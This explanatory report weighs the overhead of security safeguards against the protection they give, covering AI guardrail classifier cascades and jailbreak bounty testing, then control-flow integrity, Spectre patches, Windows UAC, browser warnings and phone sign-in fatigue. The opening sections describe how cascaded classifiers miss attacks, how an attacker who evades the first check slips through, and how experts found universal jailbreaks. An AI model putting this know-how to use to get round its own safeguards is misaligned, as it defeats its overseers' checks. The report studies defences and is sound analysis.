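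An attack that the first check misses never reaches the stronger classifier. If the first check escalates 90% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, together they catch 85.5%. Running the second on everything would catch 95%, assuming it caught the same share of all attacks. An attacker who learns to evade the first check could succeed much more often than these averages suggest.

A cascade can be more accurate than its stronger classifier alone. The two classifiers make different mistakes, so the first may screen out many harmless requests that the second would wrongly flag, while missing few real attacks. Developers can then make the second classifier stricter without blocking more harmless requests. Anthropic's final system also combines the two classifiers' scores for escalated exchanges.

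Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested this by setting each classifier to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, then running them on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks. Uber's results lacked this kind of comparison, in which no classifier can look better just by blocking more. The probe let through fewer attacks than the small model and nearly matched the stronger classifier. Combining the probe with the stronger classifier gave the best protection, better than combining two ordinary classifiers. The probe seems to have improved protection because it used information that the stronger classifier didn't have.

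### How strong is the evidence that protection held?

Cunningham and colleagues also paid testers to attack each version, because recorded attacks can't show how well a system withstands attackers who adapt to it. The researchers counted a vulnerability as serious if it produced answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

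At the 2025 design's rate, that many attempts would have turned up about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities. If the true rate had not changed, there would be roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The result therefore doesn't prove that the cheaper system is stronger, though it gives no sign that the system is weaker. With one discovery, a standard 95% confidence interval for the cheaper system's rate extends up to 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which is worse than the 2025 design's measured rate.

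The tests also changed between versions. For both cascades, the team replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000, and showed testers sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably made the test harder for the newer systems to pass. But the team also paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions, which may have discouraged testers from reporting some serious vulnerabilities. Testers no longer needed credits, so they could make more casual attempts, which would lower the rate per attempt. The versions guarded different Claude models, although the team expected this to matter less than the classifiers.

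Bounty programmes can also miss weaknesses. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the cascade that runs a small model first, but expert testers outside the programme found one using automated tools and considerable effort. A low discovery rate therefore doesn't mean that a determined expert would fail. The comparison between versions is still useful, because the same limitation applied to all of them.

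Even with these weaknesses, this is good evidence that a large cut in computing overhead need not reduce protection. Anthropic first adopted a stronger check, then reduced the computing it required and tested protection again after each change. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the ordinary classifiers did, which is the clearest sign of a trade-off. The refusal rate for chemists and biologists could therefore be much higher than the 0.05% across all traffic.

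### Wider coverage and more false alarms in 2026

Later in 2026, Anthropic accepted far more false alarms. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a model with much stronger scientific and hacking abilities. The company wrote that it was "no longer certain" that blocking a narrow selection of bioweapons questions was enough. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they detected such a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

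This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.05% of traffic, because a session can contain many requests and users still got an answer. But the company clearly chose to interrupt more harmless work in exchange for protection. The announcement doesn't state the computing overhead, so the 1% figure may not apply to these broader classifiers.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to accept the false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. The broad classifiers made Fable 5 less useful than it would have been unguarded, but they let customers start using it sooner.

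A gap in a safeguard can also lead to more lost working time than running the safeguard does. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. Service resumed on July 1, almost three weeks later. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could produce the reported results. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. It also kept a wide safety margin for the later Fable 5.1, whose classifiers Anthropic says are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

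In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could help either medicine or weapons development. It published the drop in rerouted requests but no miss rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell whether the new classifier misses more of the requests it should catch.

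## Memory-protection defences and the 5% overhead rule

Outsiders can judge protection more easily in conventional software security, where researchers publish their defences and others try to break them. The field also has an explicit rule of thumb that companies rarely adopt a defence that slows programs by more than 5% or 10%. The rule comes from work on memory corruption, one of the oldest problems in computer security. The history of that work shows what happened to protection when designers had to stay within a limit on overhead, as Uber's engineers later did with latency.

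### How control-flow integrity works

A running program keeps its data in numbered memory locations. In languages such as C and C++, the programmer has to make sure the program writes only to the right ones. Suppose a program sets aside 100 bytes for a name but doesn't check the name's length, and someone sends 300. The extra 200 bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which may include the address of the instruction the program will run next. An attacker who controls that address can take over the program.

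Attackers used to send their own instructions disguised as data. Processors can now block anything stored as data from running, so attackers instead make the program jump between fragments of its own code, in an order that does something its developers never intended.

Control-flow integrity (CFI), first described formally in 2005, restricts where a program may jump. An analysis works out the legitimate destinations for each jump whose target the program computes as it runs, and a check blocks the jump if its actual destination isn't one of them. CFI makes memory overwrites much harder to exploit, but it doesn't prevent them.

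The strength of control-flow integrity (CFI) depends on how few destinations it allows for each jump. In *Control-Flow Integrity*, Burow, Carr and colleagues (2016) give the example of a program that should call one function at one point and a different function at another. An analysis that groups functions by type may allow either function at both points, while a stricter analysis would distinguish them. The loosest versions of CFI use a single list of destinations for the whole program, which leaves an attacker many to choose from.

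### Where the 5% and 10% figures come from

The best-known statement of the rule is in a 2013 review by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, *SoK: Eternal War in Memory*. Judging by which defences were in use, they concluded that techniques with an overhead above roughly 10% "do not tend to gain wide adoption in production environments". They reported a stricter limit as an opinion, writing that "some believe" the average overhead must be below 5%, and cited the rules of a Microsoft contest as support.

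Their comparison of defences included these:

| Defence | Average slowdown | Largest slowdown | In use by 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to run data as code | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Standard address randomisation | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Stack cookies | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Shadow stack | 5% | 12% | No |
| Full address randomisation, 32-bit | 10% | 26% | No |
| Original CFI | 16% | 45% | No |
| Complete memory safety | 116% | 300% | No |

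Stack cookies and shadow stacks protect return addresses, the locations where a program resumes after finishing a function. A stack cookie is a secret value placed beside the address, so an overflow that reaches the address also changes the cookie. A shadow stack keeps a second copy of the address and compares the two.

The table suggests a limit even lower than 5%. Every defence in use had an average slowdown close to zero, and shadow stacks, with a slowdown of 5%, were not in use. But the comparison covers only about fifteen techniques, and Szekeres and colleagues took the figures from developers who had tested their own work on different machines.

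Compatibility was an obstacle as well as overhead. Many of the unused defences didn't work with existing software libraries, or required analysing the whole program at once, which is difficult when programs share libraries that change separately. Szekeres and colleagues considered the overhead of the original CFI low and blamed these compatibility problems for its failure to spread. They conclude that "performance, and especially compatibility problems" are the main barriers. Citing their review only for its 10% figure leaves out the barrier they stressed more.

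Address randomisation gives better evidence that overhead matters, because two versions of the same defence can be compared. It moves code and data to unpredictable locations, so attackers don't know where to jump. Most Linux distributions randomised the libraries but left the main program at a fixed address, because moving it as well slowed 32-bit machines by about 10%. Szekeres and colleagues attribute that choice to the overhead and warn that attackers can always get around randomisation that leaves some sections in place. The desire to avoid a slowdown led to a weaker default, but the loss of protection was limited because 32-bit machines have too few possible addresses to stop an attacker who can keep guessing.

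Even a few percent of overhead can be expensive for a large company. One with 10,000 fully loaded servers would need about 500 more to make up for a 5% overhead, and it would pay for them every year, whether or not anyone attacked it.

### The BlueHat Prize and kBouncer

The contest that Szekeres and colleagues cited was Microsoft's BlueHat Prize, which offered $200,000 for a new way to stop attackers from exploiting memory errors. Microsoft wrote in its 2011 launch slides that overhead "must be low (e.g. CPU and memory cost no more than 5%)". Microsoft gave 5% as an example of low overhead, but McCamant lists it as a flat requirement in lecture slides on the winning entry.

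Overhead was one of five considerations under practicality, which counted for 30% of the score. The others included whether a defence worked with existing applications and was reasonable to develop and deploy. Resistance to being bypassed counted for another 30%, and impact for 40%. On paper, Microsoft gave protection more weight than overhead, though overhead was easier to measure.

Microsoft (2012) announced that Vasilis Pappas, a doctoral student at Columbia University, had won the contest with kBouncer, one of 20 entries. It praised kBouncer's use of existing processor features, which reduced both performance overhead and development time. Less than a year after the contest began, Microsoft had already put technology from some of the finalists into a preview of its Enhanced Mitigation Experience Toolkit (EMET), a free tool for protecting Windows programs.

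*Transparent ROP Exploit Mitigation using Indirect Branch Tracing* (Pappas, Polychronakis and Keromytis) describes how kBouncer detects attacks. Some Intel processors record the last 16 jumps of the relevant kinds without slowing the program. Just before a program calls a Windows function that could be used for harm, kBouncer checks this record for patterns typical of an attack. In stress tests designed to trigger it constantly, overhead averaged 1% and peaked at 4%. In ordinary use, it was negligible. kBouncer needed no source code, so people could use it with programs they had already installed. It blocked every real exploit tested, including attacks on Internet Explorer and Adobe Reader.

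kBouncer was therefore cheap, convenient and apparently effective. But its tests used exploits that other people had written without kBouncer in mind.

### The attacks of 2014

Two teams soon tested what an attacker could do after studying such defences. *Out of control* (Göktaş, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2014) examined versions of CFI that gained speed by enforcing looser rules. It showed that attackers could still take over a program by reusing its code, and included a working exploit against Internet Explorer. *Stitching the Gadgets* (Davi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2014) analysed five defences, including kBouncer, another finalist, ROPGuard, and a released version of EMET. It showed that attackers with few advantages could get past these defences even on their strictest settings.

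These results mattered for products as well as prototypes, since Microsoft had been distributing EMET to the public. The defences still helped, because an attacker had to do extra work and an old exploit might fail until someone rewrote it. But the looser rules were not enough to stop attacks that reuse code, although the researchers who proposed them had argued that they were.

The standard measure of protection, the average percentage of possible jump destinations that a version of CFI removed, had failed to reveal the problem. Burow and colleagues note that nearly every version scored above 99%, so the measure couldn't separate strong versions from weak ones. It also made them all look safer than they were. In a library with 1.8 megabytes of code, removing 99.9% of destinations still leaves 1,841, which is probably enough for an attack.

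Published overheads were also hard to compare, as they are for AI guardrails. But the difference between 16% and 2% overhead is still useful to an engineer choosing a defence, while the difference between removing 99.5% and 99.9% of destinations could be almost meaningless.

### How much of the weakness came from the ceiling?

Göktaş and colleagues partly support the view that the 5% ceiling produced weak defences. They write that ideal CFI was "very expensive" and that much of the later research improved speed by loosening the rules. But they also note that many versions needed source code or debugging information, which commercial software usually doesn't come with. Without it, it is harder to determine where the program is meant to jump, so the defence has to allow more destinations.

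One of the defences that Davi and colleagues defeated, usually called bin-CFI, illustrates the second cause. It worked on finished programs without their source code, and its rules were loose even though its reported overhead was 8.5%, well over 5%. Microsoft later built a form of CFI called Control Flow Guard into its own compiler, the software that turns source code into a finished program. Burow and colleagues judged its rules about as strict as bin-CFI's but measured an overhead of only 2.3%. Access to the source code had allowed the same level of protection with much less slowdown.

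Loose rules also predate the contest. Szekeres and colleagues note that the original CFI put every function a program could call indirectly on one list. This solved a compatibility problem by letting developers replace one library without analysing the whole program again.

The hardware also limited kBouncer, independently of the overhead rule. The processor's record held only 16 jumps, and the processor couldn't alert kBouncer when the record was full. Pappas and colleagues say that checking every jump would have meant interrupting the program after every sixteenth one, which would have slowed it prohibitively, and that the processor's design didn't support this anyway. A contest with a 20% overhead limit would have allowed more frequent checks, but kBouncer would still have had to rely on the same record.

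Even so, a higher overhead limit could have allowed stronger protection on the same machines. In 2015, another team published Lockdown, which translates a compiled program as it runs and adds checks, without needing the source code. It protects return addresses with a shadow stack, which is much stricter than the rules that failed in 2014. Lockdown is far from ideal because it still allows many destinations for other kinds of jump. Its average overhead was 20%, so a company that insisted on the 5% limit could not have used it.

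The 5% overhead ceiling therefore explains some of the weakness, mainly in how defences for existing programs handled return addresses. Missing source code and processor design explain much of the rest. Stricter rules would not have removed the danger entirely. Burow and colleagues describe a 2015 study which found that some attacks could succeed even against a theoretically perfect CFI.

### Stricter protection at a lower cost

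Some later versions of CFI were fast without relying on loose rules. Burow and colleagues tested several on the same hardware and found average overheads of about 1% to 6%, compared with the 16% reported for the original CFI, and some of the new versions were stricter than the original. The benchmarks differed, and newer processors account for part of the improvement, but much of it came from a decade of research by people who wanted companies to use their work. An overhead target can encourage that kind of progress as well as shortcuts.

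Within individual designs, stricter protection still added overhead. One of the strictest versions, πCFI, had an average overhead of 4.0%. Turning off a compiler optimisation made its rules for return addresses stricter but raised the overhead to 5.8%. A company with a firm 5% limit would have had to choose the looser setting, even though the stricter one added only 1.8 percentage points.

Averages also hid large differences between programs. The first release of CFI for the LLVM compiler slowed programs by 1.1% on average but slowed one benchmark that makes many computed jumps by 7.1%. If a company's main product resembles that benchmark, the average is a poor estimate of how much CFI would slow it.

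Low overhead did not guarantee adoption. Burow and colleagues had to modify seven benchmark programs before πCFI could handle them, and few companies want to rewrite working code for a security tool. Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues wrote in *SoK: A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity* (2025) that CFI had gained traction but that developers still had no guidance on how to apply it to real software.

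Hardware reduced the overhead of some checks further. Software shadow stacks had average overheads of 3% to 14%. Research designs that moved the work into the processor protected both return addresses and other jumps with about 2% overhead. Szekeres and colleagues had left such designs out of their review, arguing that "adding new features to the hardware is unrealistic". Three years after the review, Intel announced a shadow stack for its processors, and began selling chips with the feature in 2020.

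Intel's design allows a return to go to exactly one place, but it lets other computed jumps go to any location that the compiler has marked as a valid destination. Burow and colleagues classify this second part as coarse, with one list for the whole program. The hardware thus made it possible to protect return addresses strictly with little loss of speed, but left the protection of other computed jumps much as it had been.

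Apple went further with Memory Integrity Enforcement, which it introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. The system gives each block of memory a hidden tag, and the processor checks for the matching tag whenever a program tries to use the block. This can stop many errors at the moment of corruption, before an attacker has an address to misuse. Apple keeps it switched on for the core of the operating system and for dozens of other processes. Apple had to set aside processor area and memory for the tags, and an overhead figure that compares the same phone with the checks on and off would leave out some of those resources.

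Apple could make this trade because it designs the processor, the operating system and the compiler together. Pappas could only work with the processors that people already owned. Apple can therefore meet a limit on overhead by spending money on new hardware, while someone who can change only the software may have to check less.

### Linux and Ubuntu switch off protections

Companies and software projects also revisit a defence's overhead after it is in use. In November 2018, Linux developers did this with STIBP, a protection against one form of the Spectre attack. Processors save time by guessing where a program will jump next. In this form of Spectre, an attacker's program influences those guesses so that another program leaks secrets. STIBP stops two programs that share a processor core from influencing each other's guesses.

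The developers had turned STIBP on for every program in the forthcoming Linux 4.20. The news site Phoronix then noticed that the new version was slow and traced the slowdown to this change. According to Phoronix's *Bisected*, some scientific programs took 30% longer on two Intel processors, and some Java programs took up to about 50% longer. An AMD processor in the same tests showed no slowdown.

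Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, objected that when the change was approved for stable versions, nobody had mentioned how large the slowdown was. When performance drops by half on some tasks, he wrote, people should ask "whether it was worth it". He added that security-conscious users already avoided the problem by turning off core sharing. The developer Jiri Kosina, in a 2018 reply titled *Re: STIBP by default.. Revert?*, said his own benchmarks had been noisy and inconclusive.

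Developers removed the STIBP change from two stable versions of Linux, as Slashdot's *Two Linux Kernels Revert Performance-Killing Spectre Patches* reported. For Linux 4.20, they kept STIBP but narrowed it. Phoronix's *Reworked STIBP Code Lands In Linux 4.20 To Fix The Performance* explains that it now applied by default only to programs that requested it and programs running in a common type of sandbox. Phoronix's tests showed that speed had returned to normal.

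The published benchmarks clearly changed the default, and the new one protected fewer programs. Corbet (2018), in *Taming STIBP*, noted that Linux still couldn't prevent one program from attacking another in some situations, nearly a year after Spectre became public. But the narrower default was also better targeted, because sandboxes often hold untrusted code, such as scripts on a web page, while a scientific simulation running alone on a machine faces little risk from other programs. If the developers had kept the 50% slowdown, some users might have switched off STIBP entirely, including on machines that needed it. Better measurement before release would have let the developers adopt the narrower default without first imposing the slow one on everyone.

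In 2025, Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu version of Linux, similarly chose to turn off Spectre protections in software that runs general calculations on Intel graphics chips, for an expected speed gain of up to 20%. Security staff at Intel and Canonical agreed that the core of Linux already guarded against Spectre, so the extra layer no longer added enough security to justify the slowdown. The graphics software would still warn people whose version of Linux lacked those protections.

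Canonical considered the protection's benefit as well as the slowdown. A 20% slowdown is much easier to justify if the protection stops attacks that the core protections miss. The decision was sound only if the core protections cover the same attacks on graphics chips.

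## Windows prompts, browser warnings and phone sign-in approvals

Unlike a memory-protection check, which works the same way every time, a prompt that asks a person to decide may work differently after many repetitions, because people respond differently once they have seen the same question many times. Security researchers studied this problem long before AI agents existed, and the makers of Windows and the main web browsers could count how huge numbers of people responded to prompts. Their figures help show when an interruption protects people and when it only slows them down.

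### Why people ignore security prompts

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) argued in *The Compliance Budget* that employees weigh the burden of a security rule against its benefits, and that an organisation should manage their willingness to comply as carefully as it manages money. Employees follow the rules up to a point, after which their compliance falls, so Beautement and colleagues advise organisations to use this willingness where compliance matters most.

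*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides, lists burdens that an employee may feel, such as mental effort, delay and having to restart an interrupted task. These burdens add up across tasks, and how heavy they feel matters more than how much time they measurably take.

This is a problem for overhead figures, which developers usually measure one product at a time. Suppose an employee will make at most 20 careful security decisions a day, and a new tool adds ten prompts that take two seconds each. The tool's overhead is only 20 seconds, but it uses up half of the employee's careful decisions. The employee may then stop reading another program's prompts, and the team that built the new tool would never see any resulting damage.

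Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, went further and argued that users are rational to reject security advice. The advice protects them from the direct cost of an attack, but Herley concluded that the effort of following it is a far greater burden. If a user's time is worth $15 an hour, advice that takes a minute a day, or about six hours a year, has to prevent about $90 of losses per user per year to be worth following.

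However, the person who spends the time often doesn't bear the loss. Clicking through a prompt can be sensible for an employee, who saves a few seconds, but very bad for the employer, who pays for any break-in. Herley's argument is also weaker for a warning that is nearly always right, because ignoring it is likely to cause harm.

Habituation differs from both ideas because it involves no decision. A person's response gradually weakens when something keeps happening without consequences. Someone who has closed the same dialog box forty times may click the button before reading a word, even if malicious software triggered the request. A new design can interrupt the habit, but false alarms still won't be worth reading. Approval fatigue probably combines habituation with limited patience and a reasonable guess that the next request is harmless too.

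### How Vista's prompts worked

User Account Control (UAC), which Microsoft introduced in Windows Vista, is probably the best-known security prompt that people hated. Most people used Windows as administrators, so any program they ran, including malware, could change any part of the system. Fathi reported in *User Account Control*, a 2008 post on Microsoft's Windows 7 design blog, that 75% of machines had a single account with full administrator rights.

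When an administrator signed in to Vista, Windows issued two security tokens, one with ordinary rights and one with full administrator rights. A token determines what a program may do. Programs used the ordinary token until one of them needed to install software or change a system setting. Windows then switched the display to a protected mode, in which malware couldn't imitate the prompt, and asked the user to approve. People with ordinary accounts had to enter an administrator's credentials instead.

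Part of the protection worked even if nobody read the prompt. Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* points out that the user's word processor and web browser no longer ran with administrator rights. An attacker who took over the browser could therefore do less damage, at least until the user approved something.

Fathi published several counts from customers who had agreed to share data. A "session" is everything that happens between signing in and signing out, or within 24 hours.

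| | Vista at first | Vista after its first service pack |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% |
| Different programs and tasks that triggered prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 |
| Windows components among the 50 most frequent prompters | 17 | 29 |
| Prompts that home administrators approved | 89% | 91% |

The number of programs that triggered prompts fell by 78%. Fathi credits software companies for updating their programs to run without administrator rights. According to Microsoft's 2009 article *User Account Control*, the company designed Vista's new type of administrator account to encourage such updates. Developers had a strong reason to fix a program that triggered a prompt at every launch. A program with ordinary rights interrupts nobody and gives an attacker less to exploit, so the prompts improved security in a way that didn't depend on users' answers.

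The prompts were less effective at helping users make decisions. In one of Microsoft's laboratory studies, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing the prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. Fathi worried that users were "responding out of habit" because there were so many prompts.

The approval rate of about 90%, like the 93% rate for Claude Code, is weak evidence for that worry, because careful users approve harmless requests too. Many of Vista's prompts followed directly from something the user had just done, and one customer Fathi quotes complained of constantly having to confirm instructions they had just given.

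The approval rate also didn't fall when prompts became less common, as it might have if their frequency were the main cause of careless approval. But the mix of prompts had changed too, with more of the most frequent ones coming from Windows itself, and users had good reason to approve those. The 13% figure is better evidence of a problem, because people who can't explain a prompt are unlikely to notice when one is out of place.

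Microsoft then tried new designs that showed where a file came from and whether Windows had verified its publisher. In tests, 83% of participants could explain the prompt. Fathi gives no sample sizes, and people may read more carefully in a test than at home, but the gap is so large that the original wording was surely part of the problem.

### Automatic elevation in Windows 7

Microsoft reduced the number of prompts again in Windows 7, partly by removing duplicates. In Vista, someone who ran a program from the internet often had to answer a security question from Internet Explorer and then a UAC prompt immediately after. Windows 7 merged Internet Explorer's prompts for running installers, and also merged the prompts for file operations, according to Microsoft's *What's New in User Account Control*. Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control* lists tasks that people with ordinary accounts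 could now do without a prompt, such as installing updates from Windows Update and pairing a Bluetooth device. These changes saved time and probably reduced protection only slightly.

A more controversial change was automatic elevation, which gave some of Windows' own components administrator rights without asking the user. According to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, changing a Windows setting no longer produced a prompt under the new default, but installing another company's software still did. Computerworld reported Microsoft's claim that users would see 29% fewer prompts than in Vista.

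This weakened the barrier because a malicious program with ordinary rights could try to act through a Windows component that received administrator rights automatically, and the user would see no prompt.

The number of prompts falls by the same amount whether a developer rewrites a program so that it no longer needs administrator rights or Windows grants those rights without asking. Both changes spare the user an interruption, but only the rewrite also removes a danger. Microsoft's 29% figure combines both kinds of change with the merging of duplicate prompts, so it doesn't measure how much protection users lost.

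Microsoft replied to such criticism that UAC was not a security boundary, meaning a barrier that the company promises to fix whenever someone finds a way through. Microsoft later described UAC as "more of a defense-in-depth feature", or one layer of protection among several, in a passage that Brink reproduces in *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11*. The reply was accurate about what Microsoft had promised, but when the screen changes and Windows asks for permission, most people would assume that nothing can get past without their approval.

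The lighter default also has a practical defence. Vista offered only two levels of UAC, on and off, and Fathi acknowledged that some expert users had turned it off. If the Windows 7 default stopped people from doing that, it may have protected more machines than a stricter one would have. Anyone who wanted more prompts could choose a stricter setting. Testing this defence would take a count of successful attacks under each setting, which Microsoft's figures don't provide.

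### Administrator Protection in Windows 11

Microsoft now offers a stricter alternative to UAC in Windows 11. According to Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026), it has no automatic elevation, so users must authorise every administrator action. They must also confirm their identity through Windows Hello, using a face, fingerprint or PIN.

With the stricter prompt, Windows also runs the approved program under a hidden, separate account and destroys its administrator token when the program ends. Neither step depends on the user's attention, and the separate account makes it harder for malware in the user's own account to interfere with the program.

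Microsoft disclosed the feature in an October 2025 update and, according to Brink, gradually re-enabled it in test versions. It then made the feature available in an update on August 27, 2026, but left it off by default. On October 30, Huculak (2026) reported in *I can finally say Windows Security looks like it belongs on Windows 11* that a redesigned security app included a new way to manage the feature.

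Microsoft has also changed what it promises. It earlier called Administrator Protection "a new security boundary" and offered to fix any reported security bugs, according to the description in Brink's tutorial. But the release note *August 27, 2026—KB5120998* (Microsoft, 2026) describes the feature as "not classified as a formal security boundary". Users who turn it on get more interruptions than with UAC's default, without the formal guarantee in the earlier wording.

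Compatibility is an obstacle here too, as it was for control-flow integrity. On the forum that hosts Brink's tutorial, one user reported that AMD and Logitech services asked for administrator rights at sign-in. Brink advised another user to avoid the feature "until it's fully baked". A few forum posts can't show how common the problem is, but if ordinary software asks for approval at every sign-in, people will get used to giving it. The identity check would not prevent this, because it only confirms who is at the computer. A person can look into the camera or touch the fingerprint reader without reading the request.

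### Browser warnings in 2013

Browser makers have published much better data on how people respond to warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used automatic reports from Chrome and Firefox to study 25,405,944 warnings shown during ordinary browsing. In earlier laboratory studies, most participants had ignored the connection warnings in many of the browsers tested. But in one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said being in a laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

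Akhawe and Felt studied warnings about malware, phishing (sites that trick people into giving away passwords or other information) and insecure connections. A browser shows a connection warning, which researchers call an SSL warning, when it can't confirm that it has a private connection to the real website. Someone may be intercepting the traffic, but often the owner has made a mistake with the site's certificate, the file that proves the site's identity.

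| Warning | Ignored by Firefox users | Ignored by Chrome users |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Insecure connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, so the share that people ignored is close to their miss rate. By that measure, Firefox's malware warning stopped about 93% of the dangerous visits that triggered it. This is strong evidence against the view that people ignore all security prompts. The figures cover only people who agreed to share data, but Akhawe and Felt suspected that these people might be less cautious than average, in which case people overall would ignore fewer warnings than the figures show.

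Chrome's higher rate for malware warnings may come partly from how it handled a dangerous item on an otherwise safe page. If a well-known news site loaded an advertisement from a malicious source, Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning, which people who trusted the site might not believe. Firefox blocked the advertisement and showed the rest of the page without a warning. Firefox's method interrupted people less, and it was probably also more secure in this case because it gave them no way to load the dangerous item.

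The gap for connection warnings is harder to interpret. Chrome did not let users continue to certain important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter, when their connections failed the check. Firefox usually did, but its users were probably more careful on such sites, which would lower Firefox's figure. Akhawe and Felt calculated that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

Firefox also remembered a user's decision to trust a site's certificate, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a person who turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite its certificate problem. Firefox would show two warnings, of which the person would ignore one (50%), while Chrome would show ten, of which the person would ignore nine (90%). The same behaviour produces different rates, and approval rates for coding agents have the same problem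 when users can save an allow rule.

Chrome's repeated warnings may also have made people less attentive. About 47% of those who ignored a connection warning decided within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who turned back took up to 3.5 seconds. People also dismissed the most common type of error faster than the rarer ones. Akhawe and Felt consider this a sign of warning fatigue, though people may also have been quick because they recognised a harmless error they had seen before.

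### Extra clicks and Chrome's redesign

Requiring more clicks is one simple way to add friction. Chrome's designers did this with malware and phishing warnings, expecting a second click to deter people strongly. But Chrome users ignored those warnings more often than Firefox users, who needed only one click. Firefox's connection warning took three clicks to get past, and 84% of those who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision when they see the warning, then click as many times as they have to.

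*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes a broader redesign that Google tested in 2014. The old connection warning showed the safe and unsafe choices as two similar buttons. The new one had a bright blue button for returning to safety and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". It also replaced technical language about certificates with a short statement that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information.

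Felt and colleagues randomly assigned some users of Chrome's test versions to one of four warnings. "Adherence" is the share of warnings after which people did not continue to the site.

| Text | Design | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, with a grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, with a yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone made almost no difference, while the new design raised adherence by 26 percentage points. Google released the grey version to everyone in Chrome 37 that August. Adherence rose from 37% in the last month of the old warning to 62% after the release, and was still 61% several months later. Each of these figures comes from more than 20 million warnings.

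If novelty had caused the improvement, it should have faded as people got used to the new warning. Felt and colleagues saw no decline over four months, but most Chrome users saw no more than one connection warning a month. The design might be less effective if people saw it twenty times a day.

The redesign added little delay. Continuing took one extra click, and turning back was no slower than before because the old design also had a button for it. Felt and colleagues can't separate the effect of hiding the link from that of the blue button, because every version of the new design had both. They cite earlier findings that extra steps raise adherence by 2% to 15%, depending on how complex each step is, which suggests that hiding the link doesn't explain the whole effect.

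Higher adherence to warnings can keep people from harmless pages as well as from attacks. Felt and colleagues didn't know which warnings came from real attacks, so they couldn't calculate a miss rate or a false-block rate. Suppose 1,000 of every million warnings were real and people heeded real and false warnings at the same rate. Raising adherence from 37% to 62% would stop 250 more people from continuing into an attack and turn another 249,750 away from a harmless page. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the attacks are and how much those people needed the page.

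The false alarms may also have had a benefit. Akhawe and Felt describe the view that warnings should discourage visitors even when there is no attack, because losing visitors gives website owners a reason to fix their certificates. Vista's prompts put similar pressure on software developers. In both cases, users lost time to the warnings, but the pressure later led to fewer false alarms for everyone.

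The new design did little to help people understand the danger. Felt and colleagues asked people whether ignoring the warning might let a hacker read their email or give their computer malware. With the new text, 49.2% answered correctly, compared with 37.7% for Chrome's old text, but this was no better than the 50% expected from guessing. The redesign worked mainly by steering people towards the safe choice, since most still couldn't judge the risk themselves.

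### Phone approvals and number matching

Many companies require employees to confirm a sign-in on their phones after entering a password. In early systems, employees often had to copy a six-digit code from the phone to the computer. With one-tap approval, they press "approve" on a request displayed on the phone. This method spread partly because it was quicker and easier.

Phone sign-in approvals also gave attackers a way to exploit fatigue. Someone with a stolen password can try to sign in repeatedly, and each attempt sends the employee another request. The employee may eventually approve one by accident or just to make the requests stop. The attacker controls how many requests the employee receives, whereas the number of browser warnings depends on the user's own browsing.

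Uber lost control of some of its internal systems this way in September 2022. An attacker who had a contractor's password sent the contractor repeated sign-in requests. The system blocked the attacker until the contractor mistakenly approved one of them.

In May 2023, Microsoft made number matching, a stricter method, compulsory for approval requests in its Authenticator app. The sign-in screen shows a two-digit number that the employee must type into the phone. If an attacker started the sign-in, the number is on the attacker's screen, so the employee can't approve the request without guessing the number or getting it from someone.

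An invented example shows why this matters when requests repeat. If an employee has a 5% chance of approving each unwanted request, an attacker who sends 20 has about a 64% chance of getting in. With number matching, if the same lapse leads the employee to type a random number, which is right about one time in a hundred, the attacker's chance over 20 requests falls to about 1%. In practice it might be even lower, since being asked for a number they can't see gives the employee an obvious reason to stop.

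This argument rests on the design, so it is weaker evidence than a field experiment like Chrome's. Number matching makes accidental approval much harder, but it doesn't help an employee who believes the request is genuine. An attacker can phone the employee, pretend to be from the IT department and read out the number. A fake sign-in page can also pass the employee's details to the real site and display the number that comes back.

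If number matching takes five seconds longer than a tap, a company whose 10,000 employees each approve one sign-in a day loses almost 14 hours of work daily. A manager who saw only that total might well prefer one-tap approval, even though each employee loses only five seconds and a single break-in could cost the company far more.

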